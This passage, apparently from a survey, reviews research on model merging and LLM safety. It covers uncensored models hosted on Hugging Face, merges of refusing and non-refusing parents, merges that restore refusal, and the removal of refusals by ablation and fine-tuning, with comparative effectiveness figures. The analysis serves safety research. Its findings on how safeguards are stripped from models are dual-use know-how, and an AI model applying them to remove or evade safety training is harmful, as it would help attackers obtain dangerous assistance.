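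The removal made little difference to the overall supply. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter *Transformer*, reported that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards, and that many remained in November. This is a count of tags, so it does not show a fall from the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs counted. Stokel-Walker sees the models as a test of how Hugging Face applies its own policy, and one that has become more pressing since Nvidia bought the company.

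Deleting a model also does not delete its copies. 10a Labs found that other users had repackaged each original uncensored model into compressed formats 2.4 times on average, often under separate accounts and sometimes on other sites. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms. Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies on Hugging Face, which suggests that acting against a few accounts would achieve more than acting against the many original developers. One of the three, with 936 copies, is no longer on the platform, but 10a Labs says its models remain available through further copies elsewhere.

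These figures leave out merges, which are another route. A merged model contains part of its uncensored parent's change in its own weights, so it still works without the parent's file if Hugging Face deletes the parent. Anyone can also use the merged model as a parent for new merges.

The people whom 何 quotes disagree about whether the platform should remove more. The developer of an ablation tool says that most demand comes from legitimate research. The security expert Alan Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but sees clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, not least because nobody can recall a model once it is released. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal made ablation possible, would like developers to find ways to customize a model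 without removing all of its safeguards.

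## Controlled experiments that merge refusing and non-refusing models

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose both parents, set their shares and give every model the same requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues compared several popular merging methods this way in an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), and found that the methods passed on the parents' misalignment along with their expertise. Choudhary and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that one misaligned parent can compromise a merge with aligned ones. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues generated examples of safe behavior and used them in merging methods that rely on data to decide how to combine the parents. The resulting models did well on both expertise and alignment.

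*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) is a controlled benchmark of how well models merged for their skills resist jailbreaks. It notes that common merging methods are designed to keep the parent models' skills and limit interference between their weight changes, not to preserve alignment.

### A refusing parent that dominated the merge

Choudhary and colleagues merged two models at opposite extremes of refusal, both fine-tuned from Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. They trained one on about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreak attempts, and the other on about 9,000 medical prompts to grade how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale. They then merged the models in equal parts by four methods. Because the training sets differed so much in size, they repeated the experiment with a refusing model trained on only 9,000 examples.

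| Model | Attacks refused | Attacks refused, matched data | Correct harm grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7% | 28.7% | 0.3% |
| Refusing parent | 88.0% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 58.8% | 12.7% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 58.8% | 12.9% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 69.2% | 0.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 29.2% | 0.8% |

(The harm grades are from the first experiment.)

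In the first experiment, all four merges refused attacks nearly as often as the refusing parent. Their refusal rates were only 3% to 8% of the way from that parent's rate to the grading parent's, and the halfway point would have been 44.4%. The merges also answered only 73% to 81% of harmless prompts, while the original Gemma answered 92.9%.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the relative sizes of the two weight changes. In every layer, refusal training moved the weights four to five times as far as training on harm grades did (lengths of 0.84 to 1.41, against 0.20 to 0.35). The two task vectors were almost at right angles (cosine 0.011), so refusal training did not simply cancel the other change. Linear averaging halved both changes, which left the refusal change still several times larger. TIES favors larger changes even more strongly, and when the two changes to a weight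 had opposite signs, it kept the refusing parent's sign 73.5% of the time.

The second experiment mostly supports this explanation. With less training data, the refusing parent's weights changed less, and its influence on every merge fell. TIES again produced more refusal than linear averaging. DARE-TIES instead produced a model that refused hardly more often than the original Gemma. Choudhary and colleagues think DARE's random dropping removed too many of the refusal changes, which were now smaller. Repeating the merge would show how stable that result is. The second refusing parent's refusal behavior was also weaker before merging, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the size of the changes from that of the strength of the behavior. Rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging would separate the two, but Choudhary and colleagues leave that for future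 work.

They also looked for the attention heads each model relied on, out of the 104 in this Gemma. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. The DARE-TIES merge in the first experiment still relied on only 5 of the 17 heads that only the refusing parent had relied on, yet it refused more than any other merge. Checking which parts of a parent survive is therefore a poor substitute for testing the merged model's behavior.

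These experiments did not test uncensoring, because the non-refusing parent was a harm classifier. It almost never refused because it answered dangerous requests with a grade, which does not help an attacker. Uncensoring changes a model specifically to suppress refusal, so that change should oppose the effect of refusal training rather than be orthogonal to it.

Merging probably also destroys the ability to grade more easily than the willingness to answer. The original Gemma got only 0.3% of the grades right, while random guessing among four grades would get about 25%, so most of its replies were evidently not grades at all. A merged model that reverts to ordinary prose fails the grading test but could still comply with a harmful request. If the refusing parent dominated this merge because of the size of its changes, an uncensored parent with large enough changes could do the same.

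### Merges that restore refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and several groups have tried to restore them by merging the fine-tuned model with an aligned one. Their experiments also show how much of the weakening remains after the merge.

The simplest repair is to merge the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) did this with a Llama 3 8B model they had fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. They used a classifier to identify harmful answers. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, the original model gave no harmful answers, the fine-tuned model gave them in 30.06% of cases, and the linear merge gave them in 0.32%. The merge did as well as the fine-tuned model on the medical task. Merging worked best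 when the fine-tuned model's share was 50% to 60%.

SLERP and DARE restored much less. On HEx-PHI, a second set of 330 instructions, harmful answers fell from 38.85% to 4.06% with linear merging, but only to 24.27% with SLERP and 23.41% with DARE. The SLERP result is puzzling, because SLERP should give almost the same result as linear merging for models this closely related. Farn and colleagues chose the share for each method separately, which could explain part of the gap. But they also found that harmful answers rose faster under SLERP as the fine-tuned model's share increased, so the implementations may have differed in some other way.

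One of their merges gave harmful answers less often than either parent, although the arithmetic predicts a rate between the two. On AdvBench, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 2.70% of cases, its medical fine-tune in 4.16%, and the linear merge of the two in 0.32%. These percentages amount to about 14, 22 and 2 answers out of 520, so the exception is a small one in the direction of refusal.

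Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tried a parent that refused far less. Their medical expert came from the pretrained Llama 3 8B, without the chat version's safety training. Instead of averaging the two models, their method, MergeAlign, adds both task vectors to the pretrained model at full strength:

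$$\hat\theta = \theta + \tau_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{\text{alignment}}$$

The method adds both task vectors at full strength, and lower strengths gave worse results. The share of safe answers rose from 67.8% to 99.67% on one test and from 29.74% to 98.33% on another, about the level of the aligned chat model. The average score on medical benchmarks barely changed, from 61.37 to 61.33. The method failed for a mathematics model from the Qwen family, which lost both safety and mathematical skill. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

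A more selective repair replaces only the layers that fine-tuning appears to have damaged. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, take the difference $V$ between a layer's aligned and pretrained weights as the direction of safety training. They project the layer's fine-tuning change $D$ onto it and measure how far the projection turns the change:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle D, PD\rangle}{\lVert D\rVert\,\lVert PD\rVert}, \qquad P = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

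Here $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the change and its projection. A low value means the change mostly departs from the safety direction, and SafeMERGE merges only the layers whose $\rho$ is below a chosen threshold. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the requests in one test. SafeMERGE reduced this to 8.8%, below the original model's 11.3%, and mathematical accuracy stayed at about 78%. But the second parent is a separate model with extra safety training, so the improvement over the original does not come from merging alone. Djuhera and colleagues also merged the whole fine-tuned model with the aligned original, and the result gave harmful answers to 13.5% of the requests.

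The next table shows how much of the less refusing parent's extra compliance carried over to the merged model, for whole-model merges from these studies and Choudhary and colleagues' linear merges. The first three rows count answers that a classifier judged harmful, and the last two count attacks that the model did not refuse.

| Merge | More refusing parent | Less refusing parent | Merged model | Part of the difference carried over |
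|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and its medical fine-tune, linear | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B chat model and medical expert, SLERP | 1.2% | 70.3% | 7.7% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its mathematics fine-tune | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 13% |
| Gemma refuser and grader, linear | 12.0% | 99.2% | 18.9% | 8% |
| Gemma refuser and grader, matched data, linear | 23.0% | 99.2% | 41.2% | 24% |

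In every row, the merged model stayed much closer to the parent that refused more. One would expect this if half of a change is often too little to make a model stop refusing.

These results may not hold for a deliberately uncensored parent. The less refusing parents in the table had lost refusal as a side effect, had never learned it, or gave grades instead of answers. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that a change learned from harmful examples would end refusal much sooner. Farn and colleagues used only harmless training data and left harmful data to future work.

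*When Skills Meet Safety* points out that studies such as those by Farn and colleagues and Thakkar and colleagues used fixed lists of requests, while a real attacker can adapt the wording to the model. Restored refusals may therefore be less robust than the percentages suggest.

A test can also miss harmful behavior that remains after a merge. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) studied models that were fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, and then began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Merging them with a benign model weakened the general misalignment first and left more of the bad advice in the original field. This held for four models at every level of dilution. A tester who asked only general questions would have thought the merged model safer than it was. The same could happen with a merge whose uncensored parent learned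 to comply mainly on one topic.

### Merging back toward the pretrained model

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged chat models with their own pretrained versions to reduce the overconfidence that chat training causes. Merging makes the models' confidence match their accuracy better, but it could also weaken safety training, so the researchers tested nine mixtures each for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on two benchmarks. A higher score is safer on ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language, but more hazardous on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

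Mixing a small share of pretrained weights into a chat model sharply lowered its ToxiGen score. Gemma's chat model scored 86.4 and its pretrained version 43.2, but a mixture with 90% chat model scored only 58.2, losing about two thirds of the chat model's safety advantage. The same mixture still followed instructions almost as well as the chat model, scoring 76.2 against 77.1. Qwen's ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its pretrained version's 60.3.

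Peng and colleagues had found the opposite near Llama 2's chat model, where refusal barely changed at first. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because ToxiGen does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Gemma's score also stayed within 0.1 points from the pretrained model to the halfway mixture, which looks more like the bottom of the scale than a stable level of safety. The sharp fall near the chat model still shows that a merge can keep a model useful while losing much of what safety training added.

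### The argument that such merges add no risk

Hu and colleagues argue that these mixtures create no new risk for the public, because anyone can already download the pretrained model. They call the pretrained model the "Safety Floor" and consider any mixture "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

Their own results do not fully support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, 15 of the 18 mixtures showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent, though never by more than 2.4 points. Differences this small may not matter in practice, but they show that merging does not guarantee a model at least as safe as its less safe parent.

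More seriously, the comparison leaves out usefulness. Gemma's pretrained version scored 19.4 on the instruction-following test, while the mixture with 90% chat model scored 76.2. A model that has lost part of its safety training but still follows instructions could be more useful to an attacker than a pretrained model that mostly fails to follow them. Hu and colleagues warn that developers should test such a mixture thoroughly before using it.

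The argument is stronger if the merge is compared with the most capable uncensored model already available. An attacker gains little from merging an aligned model with its own uncensored variant, because the variant is public, has much the same abilities and probably complies more often than the merge.

A merge can add risk, even when both parents are already public, if it combines low refusal with a skill the uncensored parent lacks. Suppose a company publishes an aligned model that is unusually good at finding security flaws but refuses to help with attacks, and someone merges it with an uncensored relative that lacks this skill. If the merged model keeps both the skill and the low refusal, it can give attackers help that neither parent provided.

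The risk that merging adds depends on how easily users can uncensor the model by other means. A user who wants an uncensored version of the company's model can usually ablate its refusals directly, so merging gives them little they couldn't already get easily. Merging adds more risk when a model's refusals are hard to remove directly.

### What direct removal achieves

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) removed refusals directly from six models using two methods, fine-tuning with harmful examples and refusal ablation. A trained evaluator scored the models' answers to 323 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 98.4% of the requests originally, 24.9% after fine-tuning, and 9.9% after ablation.

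Ablation reduced refusals more on three of the six models, and fine-tuning reduced them more on the other three. Ablation had little effect on a small Qwen reasoning model, which went from refusing 81.2% of the requests to refusing 70.6%. Fine-tuning lowered the same model's refusal rate to 34.8%.

Fine-tuning damaged the models' other abilities more than ablation did. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 13.4% after fine-tuning and 2.2% after ablation, and the fine-tuned models made up facts more often. An ablated model is therefore the better parent for a merge meant to preserve abilities.

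*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested a previously published ablated model. Attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, succeeded against it 82.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the original. The researchers also made their own variant, against which 55.5% of the attacks succeeded. They were interested in such models because courts need accurate translations and summaries of crimes, and the original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offense.

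These numbers are well above those of most merges in this section, but the comparison is loose because the merges did not start from ablated parents. A merge with an ablated parent should at best come close to that parent's compliance rate.

Halloran also found that refusals can return without any merge. All the ablated models refused more often after further training on about 243,000 ordinary instructions. Halloran puts the recovery at 40.5% to 69.8% for the ordinary chat models, and one reasoning model ended up refusing more than it had originally. This suggests another reason some merges unexpectedly refuse. When an ablated model is merged with a fine-tune made for another skill, the fine-tune's changes may restore some refusal, in addition to any that returns because the merge diluted the ablation.
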